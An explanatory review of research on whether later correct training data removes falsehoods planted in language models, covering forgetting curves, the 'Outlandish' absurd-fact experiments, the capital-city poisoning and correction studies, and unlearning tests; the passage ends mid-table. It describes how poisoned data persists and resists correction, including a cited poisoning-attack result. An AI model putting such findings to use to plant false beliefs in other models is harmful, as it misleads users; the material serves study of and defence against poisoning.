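# Whether later correct data overwrites falsehoods a language model learned earlier in training

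## What would it mean for correct data to overwrite a falsehood?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it uses its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the weights using trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Most of the claims the finished model can produce about the world come from this text. Many of its mistakes do too, because web text contains false claims and nothing in the training procedure marks them as false.

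A document late in a training run may correct a claim from an earlier document. The term "overwriting" reflects the hope that enough correct data will remove the earlier error. Researchers test this by deliberately adding a false claim to the training data, continuing training, and measuring what happens to the claim. For instance, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Interpreting such experiments requires some knowledge of how training works and a clear definition of what would count as the claim being gone.

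### The stages of training

Every stage of training repeats the same step. The model makes a prediction, a formula (the loss) scores it, and a program (the optimiser) nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved the score. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge. Stages differ in their text, loss and learning rate.

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the token that came next, so each update slightly raises the probability the model assigns to the current batch of documents. The largest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, with a learning rate that rose to 8 × 10⁻⁵ and then declined slowly.

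Annealing is the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls towards zero. Developers often switch to cleaner, hand-picked sources at the same time, but the loss function stays the same. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models together with their training data, calls its curated late stage mid-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's recent models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in ordinary pretraining and then 100 billion in mid-training, followed by a shorter stage of long documents.

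Continued pretraining resumes next-token training on new documents after the original run ends, usually to update a model's knowledge or specialize it. It is also the affordable way to run an experiment, and Tian and Rizoiu used it to introduce their false capitals.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example conversations. The loss counts only the tokens of the assistant's reply. Preference training takes pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning samples replies from the model itself, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

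In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the later training stages of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. Those stages followed about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining.

| Stage | Data | Updates | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training (annealing) | 50 billion tokens | 23,852 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, falling to 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 861,812 examples, twice over | 13,466 | 3 × 10⁻⁵, falling to 0 |
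| Preference training | 371,767 pairs of replies | 2,905 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, falling to 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, in two parts | 29,689 and 7,499 prompts | about 5,200 in each part | 5 × 10⁻⁷, constant |

Multiplying a stage's average learning rate by its number of updates gives a rough estimate of how far the stage can move any single weight. By this estimate, mid-training can move a weight about four times as far as supervised fine-tuning, and roughly a hundred times as far as preference training and reinforcement learning combined. However, even a small move can change an answer if it is in the right direction, and the direction depends on the data. If a stage's data never cover a fact, the stage can still shift the probabilities of answers about it, but only as a side effect.

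### Probabilities in place of beliefs

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text rather than storing a list of sentences it holds true. After the words "The capital of France is", a model might give Paris a probability of 0.6 and Berlin 0.3, with the remainder spread over everything else. Keeping both answers can minimize the training loss. If seven in ten documents with this opening continue with Paris and three in ten with Berlin, the best probabilities a model can assign are 0.7 and 0.3. A correction contributes to the loss in the same way as any other text.

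Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, conclude from this that a model that has only been through pretraining may have no beliefs at all. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of such a model are defective if they predict the text badly. An inaccurate picture of the world that fits the text is therefore not defective by that standard. They argue that post-training can change this, since human raters can reward replies for being true.

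Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask whether a model has one set of beliefs or expresses those of different speakers depending on the context. A model could complete "According to the encyclopedia, the capital is" with the truth and "My uncle always said the capital was" with the falsehood, and both might be good predictions. They also see no reason why a little fine-tuning should make a model revise its beliefs if it never learned how to. A person who learns that the capital of France is Paris stops believing it is Berlin because the two claims conflict, but a model has to get the same result from many small changes to its probabilities.

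It helps, then, to measure how strongly the model prefers one answer, as well as which one it prefers. The margin does this:

margin = ln p(true answer) − ln p(false answer)

The sign of the margin shows which answer the model prefers, and its size shows by how much. Suppose two models both give the true answer a probability of 0.6. Model A gives the false answer 0.3, so its margin is ln 2, about 0.7. Model B gives the false answer 0.001, so its margin is ln 600, about 6.4. Both models would get the same result on a quiz that records only the top answer.

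A leading phrase in the prompt or further training on another subject might raise the false answer by one unit on this scale, relative to the true one. The ratio of true to false would then shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7. In Model A it would drop from 2 to 0.74, making the falsehood the more likely answer. In Model B it would drop from 600 to about 220, leaving the true answer far more likely. Even without such a change, sampling answers according to the models' probabilities would produce the falsehood three times in ten from Model A and once in a thousand from Model B.

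A model can still answer a quiz question correctly after its margin for the true answer has almost disappeared. With 500 false statements per capital in its training data, Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model, a Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, still ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases. In those 15, the margin had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 per token, so the true capital was ahead by a ratio of only about 1.16 to 1.

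### Overwriting and suppression

Correct data overwrites a falsehood if the falsehood no longer affects the model under any test applied. It suppresses the falsehood if the model gives the true answer but still stores the falsehood, which can still affect its output. A single question can't distinguish the two, because the model gives the true answer in both cases.

A network can store something without showing it, and this is easiest to see in a very small network. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies networks in which an output unit stays silent until its input passes a threshold. After training to suppress one output, a usable signal for it could remain below the threshold, and restoring a single number, the unit's bias, to its earlier value partly exposed the signal again. The study does not claim that large language models behave the same way, but it does show that a network can retain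 information about an output that has gone silent.

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen training data, offers a stricter standard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for cases where the updated model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the data. Because training involves chance, they compare the distribution of models that the removal procedure produces with the distribution that retraining would produce. The distance between the two must stay within a stated tolerance. Replacing one answer with another does not meet this standard, so they class it as editing. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, notes that true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, and presents suppression as the pragmatic alternative.

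For planted falsehoods, the workable equivalent is a clean control, a model that went through the same training with true statements in place of the false ones. A clean control also sets the right target, which is above zero because any model gives Berlin some probability. In a guessing game that Tian and Rizoiu built on their models' answers, the truthfully trained models picked the false capital in 0.3 to 6.9% of rounds, depending on the model. A corrected model that matched its own clean control would have nothing left to repair that the game could detect.

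### Tests, from the weakest to the strongest

Since overwriting means that no test finds the falsehood, a claim of overwriting is only as good as the tests behind it.

The easiest test to run is the direct probe, which gives the model a question about the altered fact or a sentence opening to complete with it. A pass shows only that the margin is above zero for that wording, by any amount. It doesn't establish what the model will write when it answers freely, because the probe only compares the scores of two given answers. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found responses that asserted the planted claim although the true answer had scored higher.

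Training on one sentence may correct that sentence and little else, so testers also reword the question, translate it or put it inside a longer one. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) made an early case for judging models by this kind of consistency. Yoon and colleagues cite several unlearning studies in which rewording a question was enough to bring back content that the model had supposedly lost. If a model passes these tests, its answer does not depend on one phrasing. But every rewording tests the same fact, and a large enough set of corrective documents could train the model on all of them.

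Related questions ask for something that follows from the fact. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) lists this as "portability", one of four standard tests for edited models. The others are reliability (the direct probe), generalization (rewordings of it), and locality (whether unrelated answers stay the same). Success on related questions suggests that the correction has carried over to connected facts. Hase and colleagues found that this is where edits go wrong. They trained models from scratch on artificial sentences, worked out what an ideal reasoner would conclude from each edit, and found that the models' probabilities for related facts diverged from those conclusions. Failures are harder to interpret outside such a controlled setting, because what follows from a fact is often a matter of degree, and the model may be bad at the inference whichever capital it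 starts from.

Tests of downstream use go further by setting tasks that depend on the fact without asking for it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They then had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety protocols for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A correct result on a task like these matters much more than a correct quiz answer, because a falsehood does its damage when the model uses it. Models can do well on direct questions and still do badly on use. In Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model, facts that passed the direct probe accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the choice switched from the true capital to the planted one. In one of their experiments, models that had gone on to train on the true capitals named them almost every time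 but played the game at about chance. Interpreting a bad result requires a control trained only on true statements, because extra training can spoil decisions without any falsehood. Some models trained this way answered every direct question correctly but failed most decisions of another kind.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates true from false statements. A probe can reveal a mismatch between what a model writes and how it represents the claim. When Slocum and colleagues only instructed a model to accept a false fact, it used the fact in its work, but its activations still differed from those for real knowledge. However, a probe may find a trace of the old claim that doesn't affect any answer, or miss a trace because the probe is too weak. *Hidden not Deleted* reports that, in small networks, stronger probes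 recovered information from an output that training had already weakened.

The most demanding test is to train the corrected model a little more and see whether the falsehood comes back. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) does this with erased concepts. It compares question-answering accuracy after erasure with accuracy after relearning, and counts a small gap as robust erasure. Yoon and colleagues add a test using quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory, which targets no particular fact but has exposed supposedly forgotten material. Such tests could easily reverse a correction if the model favors the correct answer by only a thin margin. If the extra training restates the falsehood, the test needs a control model that never learned it, since any model will learn a false claim repeated often enough. If the corrected model learns the claim sooner than the control does, that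 suggests the falsehood was not fully overwritten. If it takes just as long, that is about the best available evidence of overwriting, although it covers only the kinds of further training tried.

Models do not fail these tests in a fixed order, so passing or failing one test does not show that a model would pass or fail another. One model that Slocum and colleagues trained on documents where gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as an error when told to critique a text. Tian and Rizoiu's eight models, after 1,000 false statements per capital, preferred the planted capital on 95.8 to 100% of direct probes but chose it in only 2.7 to 21.3% of game rounds.

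### Falsehoods and outdated facts

Much of the evidence on old and new claims concerns facts that changed. Theresa May was the British prime minister in 2018, and a good model should keep that fact with its date so that it can answer questions about 2018 correctly. But "The capital of France is Berlin" was never true, so a model should retain at most that somebody said it.

Research on updating models does not always distinguish falsehoods from outdated facts. Wang and colleagues describe a common scheme in which a model should retain time-invariant world knowledge, remove outdated knowledge and acquire new knowledge. Removal is the right aim for a falsehood, but it goes too far for an outdated fact, because only the model's answer about the present needs to change.

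Experiments on outdated facts can give some indication of how much correct text it takes to overwrite a falsehood, because in both cases the same kind of small training updates must make a new answer become more likely than an old one after the same prompt. But old documents contain dates, tenses and names from their time, which a model can use to reconcile them with newer text. A planted falsehood and its correction may not contain such cues.

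An outdated fact also fits with related true facts, such as the cabinet and the election that went with the prime minister. A falsehood often conflicts with the rest of what the model has learned, and Slocum and colleagues found that planted claims that contradict basic world knowledge are brittle. That would make an absurd falsehood easier to overwrite than an outdated fact. A plausible invention about an obscure subject conflicts with much less, so it could be either easier or harder to overwrite than an outdated fact.

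## Does a falsehood fade if training continues without it?

Most false claims in a training set are never rebutted. For example, a model might train once on a web page that misstates the date of a minor battle, then on a trillion tokens about other things. Because the model uses the same weights for every subject, training on those tokens can still weaken the false claim. Since 2024, several groups have planted text in training data and measured how much of it the model retains. Their results depend a lot on how they define retention.

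### The forgetting curve

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, made one of the first detailed measurements. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, and resumed pretraining on the original data. To some batches they added passages, written by GPT-4, about things that do not exist. One described the fortieth government of Mars under a prime minister called Zorgon. They trained the model on 40 of the passages once, on another 40 ten times in identical form, 100 updates apart, and on a further 40 ten times in different wordings. The model then trained for 1,500 more updates on ordinary text.

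The researchers tracked the log-probability of the last few words of test sentences. Some test sentences repeated the passage word for word, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine several of its statements. After each insertion the log-probability rose over several updates, because the optimiser spreads the effect of a batch over the steps that follow, and then it sank. To describe the sinking, Chang and colleagues defined retainability, the fraction of the total gain that is left:

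R(t) = [ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ(before) is the log-probability before the first insertion, ℓ(peak) is the highest value in the 50 updates after the last insertion, and ℓ(t) is the value t updates after that peak. R is 1 at the peak and falls to 0 when the probability of the invented answer returns to its level before the first insertion.

Plotted against the logarithm of t, R fell roughly along a straight line:

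R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁)

The decay constant a measures how fast the gain disappears. The paper calls the decay a power law, but the formula is logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in training removes the same share of the gain, so the model loses as much between the 10th and the 100th update as between the 1,000th and the 10,000th.

For the 7-billion-weight model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, with identical repetitions and word-for-word test sentences, the fitted line implies that half of the gain is gone 250 updates after the peak and some 30% is left after 1,500. The line's decay constant was 0.25, and it reaches zero at 11.02 in units of "log(Tokens)". The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but it must be 10, because with a natural logarithm the gain would vanish after 61,000 tokens, a tiny part of a single batch of 4.2 million. The zero point is therefore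 about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 updates. At 0.25 per factor of ten, the fall from 1 to 0 takes four factors of ten, so the line starts from 1 about 2.5 updates after the peak.

The measurements stop there. The figure of 25,000 updates extrapolates the line to about 17 times the observed period. For scale, 105 billion tokens is about as much text as the whole mid-training stage of Olmo 3. The same arithmetic gives these values for the model's other tests:

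| Test sentence | Decay constant, identical repetitions | Updates to zero | Decay constant, reworded repetitions | Updates to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 0.25 | 25,000 | 0.21 | 56,000 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 23,000 | 0.23 | 21,000 |
| Combining statements | 0.20 | 50,000 | 0.15 | 181,000 |

The last figure lies 120 times beyond the data, so it is best not taken literally. The decay constants are more trustworthy. Identical repetition produced a larger gain than rewording, but the gain faded faster, and the two had reached a similar level about 1,000 updates after the last insertion. The slower fading with rewording is not a robust result, because in the 1-billion-weight model at the same stage, reworded passages faded slightly faster than identical ones.

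Learning rate and batch size also affected how quickly the model forgot. Near 1.5 trillion tokens, when OLMo's learning rate had fallen to less than half its earlier value, the first decay constant in the table dropped from 0.25 to 0.20. When Chang and colleagues gave all the checkpoints the same constant learning rate, the late checkpoint no longer forgot more slowly. Smaller batches sped up forgetting. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the decay constant rose to 0.31 and the estimated zero point came after 1/37 as many tokens.

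A planted falsehood can stop being the model's preferred answer long before R reaches zero. Suppose a model favours Paris over Berlin by a margin of 3, and false statements then raise Berlin's log-probability by 5, leaving a margin of −2. If nothing else changes, the margin returns to zero once 40% of the gain has faded, which takes only about 100 updates on the 25,000-update curve. The rest of the gain would keep the margin below 3 for much longer, but a quiz would not detect this because the model would already prefer Paris again.

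But this calculation uses a curve for invented facts, which had no true answer to compete with, and real falsehoods can be more persistent. In Tian and Rizoiu's capital-city experiment, the false capitals survived background training, though they had been repeated far more often than Zorgon. A claim also fades only if it stops appearing in the training data. If it reappears before the last gain has gone, the gains add up, which is how Chang and colleagues explain why models learn popular facts and miss rare ones. By the same reasoning, a popular myth reappears too often to fade, so we can expect background training to weaken only rare falsehoods.

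### Longer runs

Later experiments followed planted text for much longer than 1,500 updates. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorization, includes runs in which 256 copies of each text appear during a limited part of training. The researchers tested the models every 2,000 updates, up to 48,000. Memory of Wikipedia passages rose while copies were being inserted and decayed after they stopped. At the end of training, models that had seen the inserted texts only early did worse on them than models that had seen them late. These results agree with the earlier curve, though the texts were ordinary and the tests measured whether the models had memorized them.

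Banaei and colleagues found that most of the trace a document leaves in OLMo 2 1B disappears as training continues. They inserted documents once each, at different points of a training stage, and followed the models from checkpoint to checkpoint. The fading could not be seen from the final checkpoint alone, where a document from early in the stage was as easy to detect as one from late in it, despite some 45 billion tokens of training in between. Two effects had cancelled out. Early documents had the longest time to fade, while late documents left a weaker trace to begin with because the learning rate was low when they arrived. Banaei and colleagues warn that this cancellation depends on their learning-rate schedule. That may be why *Hubble* shows early insertions ending lower than late ones.

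A single test of a finished model can't show how much of a falsehood has faded. That requires testing checkpoints during training, and even that tends to understate the fading. In Banaei and colleagues' runs, the first test came on average 495 updates after the exposure, when the steepest part of the fall was already over. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that planted behaviours, as opposed to facts, also weaken slowly under further pretraining on clean text.

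### Absurd claims that lasted 10,000 updates

The best-known evidence that falsehoods can persist comes from fine-tuning. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) worked with PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion weights, while it trained on instructions and responses. They wrote five absurd passages, with at least 200 wordings of each, and called the dataset Outlandish. In one passage, mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. Each passage contained four to six keywords that were unexpected in context, such as "79" and "Uranus". They counted a keyword as recalled if the model predicted it correctly from the preceding text of the passage.

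Before the insertions, the model recalled none of the keywords. After 200 presentations it recalled them, and it still did after 10,000 more updates without the passage. Some keywords lasted that long after only ten presentations. Forgetting was fast at first and then seemed to level off, but a logarithmic decline would also look like that over a limited period. A score based only on whether the keyword ranks first can also stay flat while the keyword's probability falls.

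Sun and colleagues then varied the content of the passages. They wrote mundane versions that used the same keywords in sensible sentences and scrambled versions that put the words in random order. The model forgot both much sooner than the absurd passages. The researchers concluded that a claim lasts longest when it is surprising but coherent.

That seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that planted claims are brittle when they contradict basic world knowledge, but the two groups tested different things. Sun and colleagues gave the model most of a passage and checked whether it supplied the unexpected word. A model could do this without being able to use the claim in a task or defend it when challenged. The study also didn't compare true and false statements that were equally surprising, so falsity may not have affected how long the model retained the passages.

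The keywords did appear in other answers, an effect Sun and colleagues call priming. After training on the Uranus passage, the model used 79 for the running speed of mammals and the distance they travelled. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) extended Outlandish to 1,320 texts and found that the keywords' probability before training predicted the amount of priming. This supports the idea that surprise affects at least how far a new claim spreads.

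Most of these experiments used batches of two examples, so 10,000 updates covered only 20,000 examples, too few to fill ten of the 2,048-sequence batches that Chang and colleagues used. Each insertion also made up half of its batch, whereas an invented passage in the OLMo experiment shared its batch with thousands of ordinary documents. Sun and colleagues also tried other fine-tuning datasets, models from 128 million to 24 billion weights, and, on a smaller model, batches of up to 32. The absurd passages lasted across the other datasets and model sizes. But instruction data are much narrower than pretraining data, and a test on five passages is weak evidence about whether an ordinary error in a web page would last.

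### Why the instruction data left the claims alone

To find out why, Sun and colleagues added up the weight changes from the false passages and, separately, those from the fine-tuning task, then compared their directions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. The changes from two successive blocks of false passages had a similarity of 0.88. The changes from the false passages and the task had a similarity of 0.003, so training on the task neither reinforced the false claims nor undid them.

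The memory was also stored in a small part of the network. The model still recalled the keywords after Sun and colleagues cancelled the smallest 90% of the weight changes from the false passages, but not after they cancelled the largest 20%.

Their remedy uses this concentration. The false passages are mixed into ordinary training. After every 500 updates, the program compares each weight with its value before those updates, keeps the largest 15% of the changes, and undoes the rest. At the end of training, it applies the same cut to the total change. Keyword recall fell almost to zero, while performance on the main task barely declined. This result held across a 32-fold range in how often the false passage appeared.

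Keeping only the largest changes removes the memory of the false passage, even though that memory depends on large changes. This is likely because the ranking covers everything the model learned in those 500 updates. The false passage appears rarely and the task appears in every batch, so the changes that matter for the passage are probably smaller than those for the task and fall below the cutoff.

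If so, the method would discard rare truths along with rare falsehoods, making it a poor fit for pretraining, where most facts are rare. It also has to run while the model is training on the false text, so it can't remove a claim the model has already learned. A keyword score near zero is not enough to show that a claim was overwritten. The 2025 study aimed to limit a claim's spread without removing the claim itself. It used its own pruning method, called "ignore-k", and a second technique that rewrites the training text. Together they cut priming by 50 to 95% while the model kept its ability to learn the new information.

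### Losing the answer before the fact

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) shows that a short-term drop in recall doesn't necessarily mean a model has lost a fact. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on documents about invented people and kept testing facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts collapsed before the model had learned almost any of the new ones. It then recovered without further training on the old facts, so they were evidently still in the weights. Recall began to erode only later. When the new documents described real entities, recall collapsed in the same way but did not recover.

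The proposed explanation is that the model first learns what all the new answers have in common, which causes a general shift that disturbs unrelated answers. Once the model has learned this common pattern and has to learn each new fact separately, training reverses the shift. The shift stays if the new facts keep sharing something useful. Anyone who tested a planted falsehood during the collapse would wrongly conclude that it was gone.

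*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The experimenters trained a model on one fact and then on ten others. Afterward, the model answered questions about the first fact correctly about 8 or 9% of the time if the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48% of the time if they came as varied examples. How the first fact had been written made little difference. Even when the model no longer answered questions about an earlier fact correctly, it could still assign sentences stating that fact a higher probability than it had before training.

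These experiments used facts that nobody was trying to remove, but the same should apply to falsehoods. Whether a planted claim seems to fade depends partly on the unrelated text that comes later, and a model's failure to repeat it when asked is weak evidence that it is gone. Some forgotten material also returns. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that a model memorized email addresses, lost them, and then produced them again after training on text that overlapped with them.

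### When the number fades and the story stays

A claim usually has several parts, and they may not fade together. Tian and Rizoiu studied this with real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 people for arson in New South Wales. The posts got both the count and the legal wording wrong. Police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people, many of them for matters other than arson, and had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately.

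Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs for each. They identify the model as Qwen3.5 in the main text but as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller and older model, in the appendix with the training details. Each run had 250 updates, and in the runs on false posts, the 100 false passages supplied 1.76% of the tokens. At two points in each run, they asked the model how many people the police had charged over deliberate fires. A fixed rule checked whether each answer exceeded 50, which the correct count does not, and whether it exceeded 100.

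Between the two points, replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48 in the models trained on the false posts, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Most of the replies that had given 183 now gave 133, which is just as wrong for both thresholds. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that the models had lost the exact figure but kept the impression of a large number.

The neutral models' wrong decisions also rose, from 55 to 68 of 96, and these models often answered 133 without having seen the posts. The falsely trained models went from making 23 more wrong decisions than the neutral ones to making 18 more, so their rise to 86 can't count as a delayed effect of the falsehood. The conditions still differed at the end of training, with 86 wrong decisions after the false posts, 68 after neutral text, and 48 after corrected posts. But that difference rests on three runs per condition, and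 each reply counts twice because it is checked against both thresholds.

Tian and Rizoiu also don't say where in the run the false passages appeared. The two checkpoints are at "microsteps" 252 and 1,000. Since a run has 250 updates, four microsteps seem to make up one update, which would put the first checkpoint a quarter of the way through training and the second at the end. If some of the false passages came after the first checkpoint, the number 183 faded while the model was still being trained on it, and the experiment is not a pure case of training without the falsehood.

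The evidence for the story of the arrests is stronger. When the researchers asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, models trained on the false posts said people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 false answers contained the number 183, so checking for that number would have missed the other 8.

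To find out which part of the posts taught the story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that varied the count and the wording separately. They trained new models on each version and collected 12 answers per version:

| Count in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arrests | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Charges | 0 | 5 |
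| 183 | Arrests | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the two errors independently. Models trained on the arrest wording learned the false story even when the correct count appeared beside it, and one wrote that "24 people" had been "arrested for arson". None of these models described the 24 as charged, while models trained on the other wording did so in at least half of their answers.

A specific number is thus the part of a claim most likely to fade, while the account of what happened is more likely to stay. The OLMo measurements fit this pattern, since in nearly all tests of the larger model, its ability to make inferences by combining statements faded more slowly than its memory of the exact sentences. But the bushfire experiment tracks only the number over time and compares the story across models. No one has yet measured how long a false story lasts once a model is no longer trained on it.

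## Do later documents that state the truth repair the model?

Background training doesn't reliably remove a falsehood, but training the model on text that states the truth works very well on direct questions. In all of Tian and Rizoiu's correction experiments, models went back to giving or preferring the true answer almost every time. However, some of these models could no longer use the fact in a simple game, and the reason is still unclear.

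### An early attempt with LLaMA 2

In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) tried to repair a model that had learned to give false answers in general. Cho collected about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. ChatGPT wrote a sound explanation of the right answer to each question and a bogus explanation of a wrong one. Cho then fine-tuned LLaMA 2, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, on the wrong answers alone.

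The model gave wrong answers even on subjects outside its training data. Cho asked it whom to visit when sick, and it chose an engineer over a doctor, praising engineers' problem-solving skills. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 19.7%, compared with 57.5% for a copy trained on the right answers. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model must still have had some information about the right answers in order to avoid them.

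When Cho retrained this model on the right answers, most benchmark scores recovered substantially but stayed below those of the copy trained only on right answers. The remaining gap may be due to the extra round of fine-tuning rather than the false answers, because fine-tuning can lower scores by itself. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 77.4% to 73.3% after training on documents that correctly named Spain's capital. To rule this out, Cho would have needed a control trained on right answers in both rounds. The model had also learned to answer wrongly in general, so its partial recovery may not show how well a model recovers from learning a single false fact.

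### How the capital-city experiments work

Tian and Rizoiu worked with single facts and included the control that Cho's experiment lacked. In their main correction experiment, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on text that gave 11 countries their true capitals. They trained a second, poisoned copy on the same text, but with each country given the capital of another country on the list. This stage lasted 2,048 updates, or about 2.1 million tokens, and the poisoned copy's text contained no true statements about the 11 capitals.

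The researchers then trained each copy in two separate ways, each for another 2,048 updates. The corrective continuation repeated the earlier training schedule with the true statements, and the background continuation used text without the statements about these capitals. This gave them four models to compare at the same total amount of training. They ran the whole procedure three times, with different countries and a different random seed each time.

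Direct probes compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals after five sentence openings per country, giving 55 comparisons per run. To test how the model used the facts in a task, the researchers built a game, Guess the Capital. Each board has eight cities: the true capital, the planted one and six others. Without seeing the board, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed program uses the answers to pick a city.

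The program works like an error-correcting code. Each city has its own pattern of seven yes-or-no answers, and any two patterns differ in four places. The program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single wrong answer never changes the result. It picks Berlin over Paris only if the model's answers match Berlin's pattern on at least three of the four questions where the two cities differ, or on two if the tie-break favors Berlin. Random answers would lead to the true capital on one board in eight, or 12.5%.

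The model doesn't write out its answers either. For a group S of four cities, the program asks whether the capital is in S and computes

ℓ(S) = ln p("true") − ln p("false")

It repeats this for the four cities not in S and counts the answer as yes if ℓ(S) is at least as large as the other group's value. A general preference for the word "true" does not affect the result, because it raises both values equally.

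To isolate the effect of the poisoning history, Tian and Rizoiu combined the game scores of the four models:

Δ = (P_correction − P_background) − (C_correction − C_background)

P is the game accuracy of a model that started out poisoned, and C is the game accuracy of one that started out clean. Suppose the poisoned models score 10% after correction and 70% after background training, while the clean models score 88% and 90%. Relative to background training, correction lowers accuracy by 60 points in the poisoned models and by 2 points in the clean ones. The contrast is −60 − (−2) = −58 points, the part of the loss that depends on having learned the false capitals first.

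The formula is only useful if the clean models can still play the game after further training. The researchers screened nine combinations of three models and three kinds of fact (capitals, atomic numbers and US postal abbreviations), and six failed because the clean models were too weak at the game from the start. The clean models stayed above 80% throughout in only one of the other three combinations, Qwen with capitals.

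### Correct answers, failed decisions

After correction, the poisoned Qwen models preferred the true capital in 53 to 55 of the 55 direct comparisons in each run (96.4 to 100%). In the game, they picked it on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below chance. Clean models given the same correction picked it on 88.4%.

The contrast was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points in the three runs. The corrected models were about equally bad at the game, all scoring between 6.5 and 17.1%. The contrast was smaller in the −27.3 run because background training, which used text without the statements about these capitals, also lowered the poisoned model's score considerably. The published ranges imply that it fell from at least 81% to no more than about 62%. No clean model suffered a comparable loss.

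Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the factual answer but not the decisions built on it. However, the decisions failed during the correction itself. Before it, the poisoned models still picked the true capital on 81.1 to 93.5% of boards. Training on false sentences had changed how they completed sentences about capitals but left most of their true-or-false answers intact.

### Did the falsehood come back?

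The false capitals won on only 25 of 825 boards, whereas picking cities at random would have given them about 103 wins. If they had returned, they should have won many more. Unrelated cities won on 711 boards. On 696 boards, the models lost even though they preferred the true capital after all five sentence openings.

The answers behind these picks barely depended on which answer was correct. The models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of those for which it was wrong. This looks like damage to the models' ability to answer such questions, or to apply the fact in them, rather than the result of believing that Berlin is the capital of France.

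The false capitals may still have influenced the corrected models. On each board, three of the seven questions put the true and false capitals in the same group of four, so both capitals lead to the same correct answer. The corrected models got only 39.1% of these questions right, compared with 86.1% for corrected clean models. Since their accuracy over all questions was close to 50%, they must have got about 59% right when the two capitals were in different groups. A bias against the false capital would produce this pattern. If Paris is the true capital and Berlin the false one, a model that rejects every group containing Berlin will be right when Paris is in the other group and wrong when Paris is in the same group. This bias would also explain why the false capital won less often than chance. Tian and Rizoiu don't draw this conclusion, and with only three runs the pattern could be due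 to chance.

They don't identify what caused the damage either. One plausible explanation is that training on the true statements changes little that matters in a clean model, which already predicts them well, but has to reverse 11 associations at once in a poisoned model. The weight changes this requires could disturb other things the model uses to play the game.

The form of the corrective data may also have contributed. The capital-city corrections repeated statements about a small set of facts. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, training on repeated statements hurt recall of earlier facts more than training on varied examples did. The game scores might have recovered with more training, as recall did in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, but they were still near chance after 2,048 updates.

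### False statements beside true ones

In a second version of the experiment, Tian and Rizoiu kept the true statements in the data and added the false ones. For each affected country, the model trained on 465 true statements and 1,000 false ones. Correction then worked much better:

| Result for the poisoned models | False statements replaced true ones | False statements added to true ones |
|---|---|---|
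| Direct preference for the true capital after correction | 96.4–100% | 98.8% |
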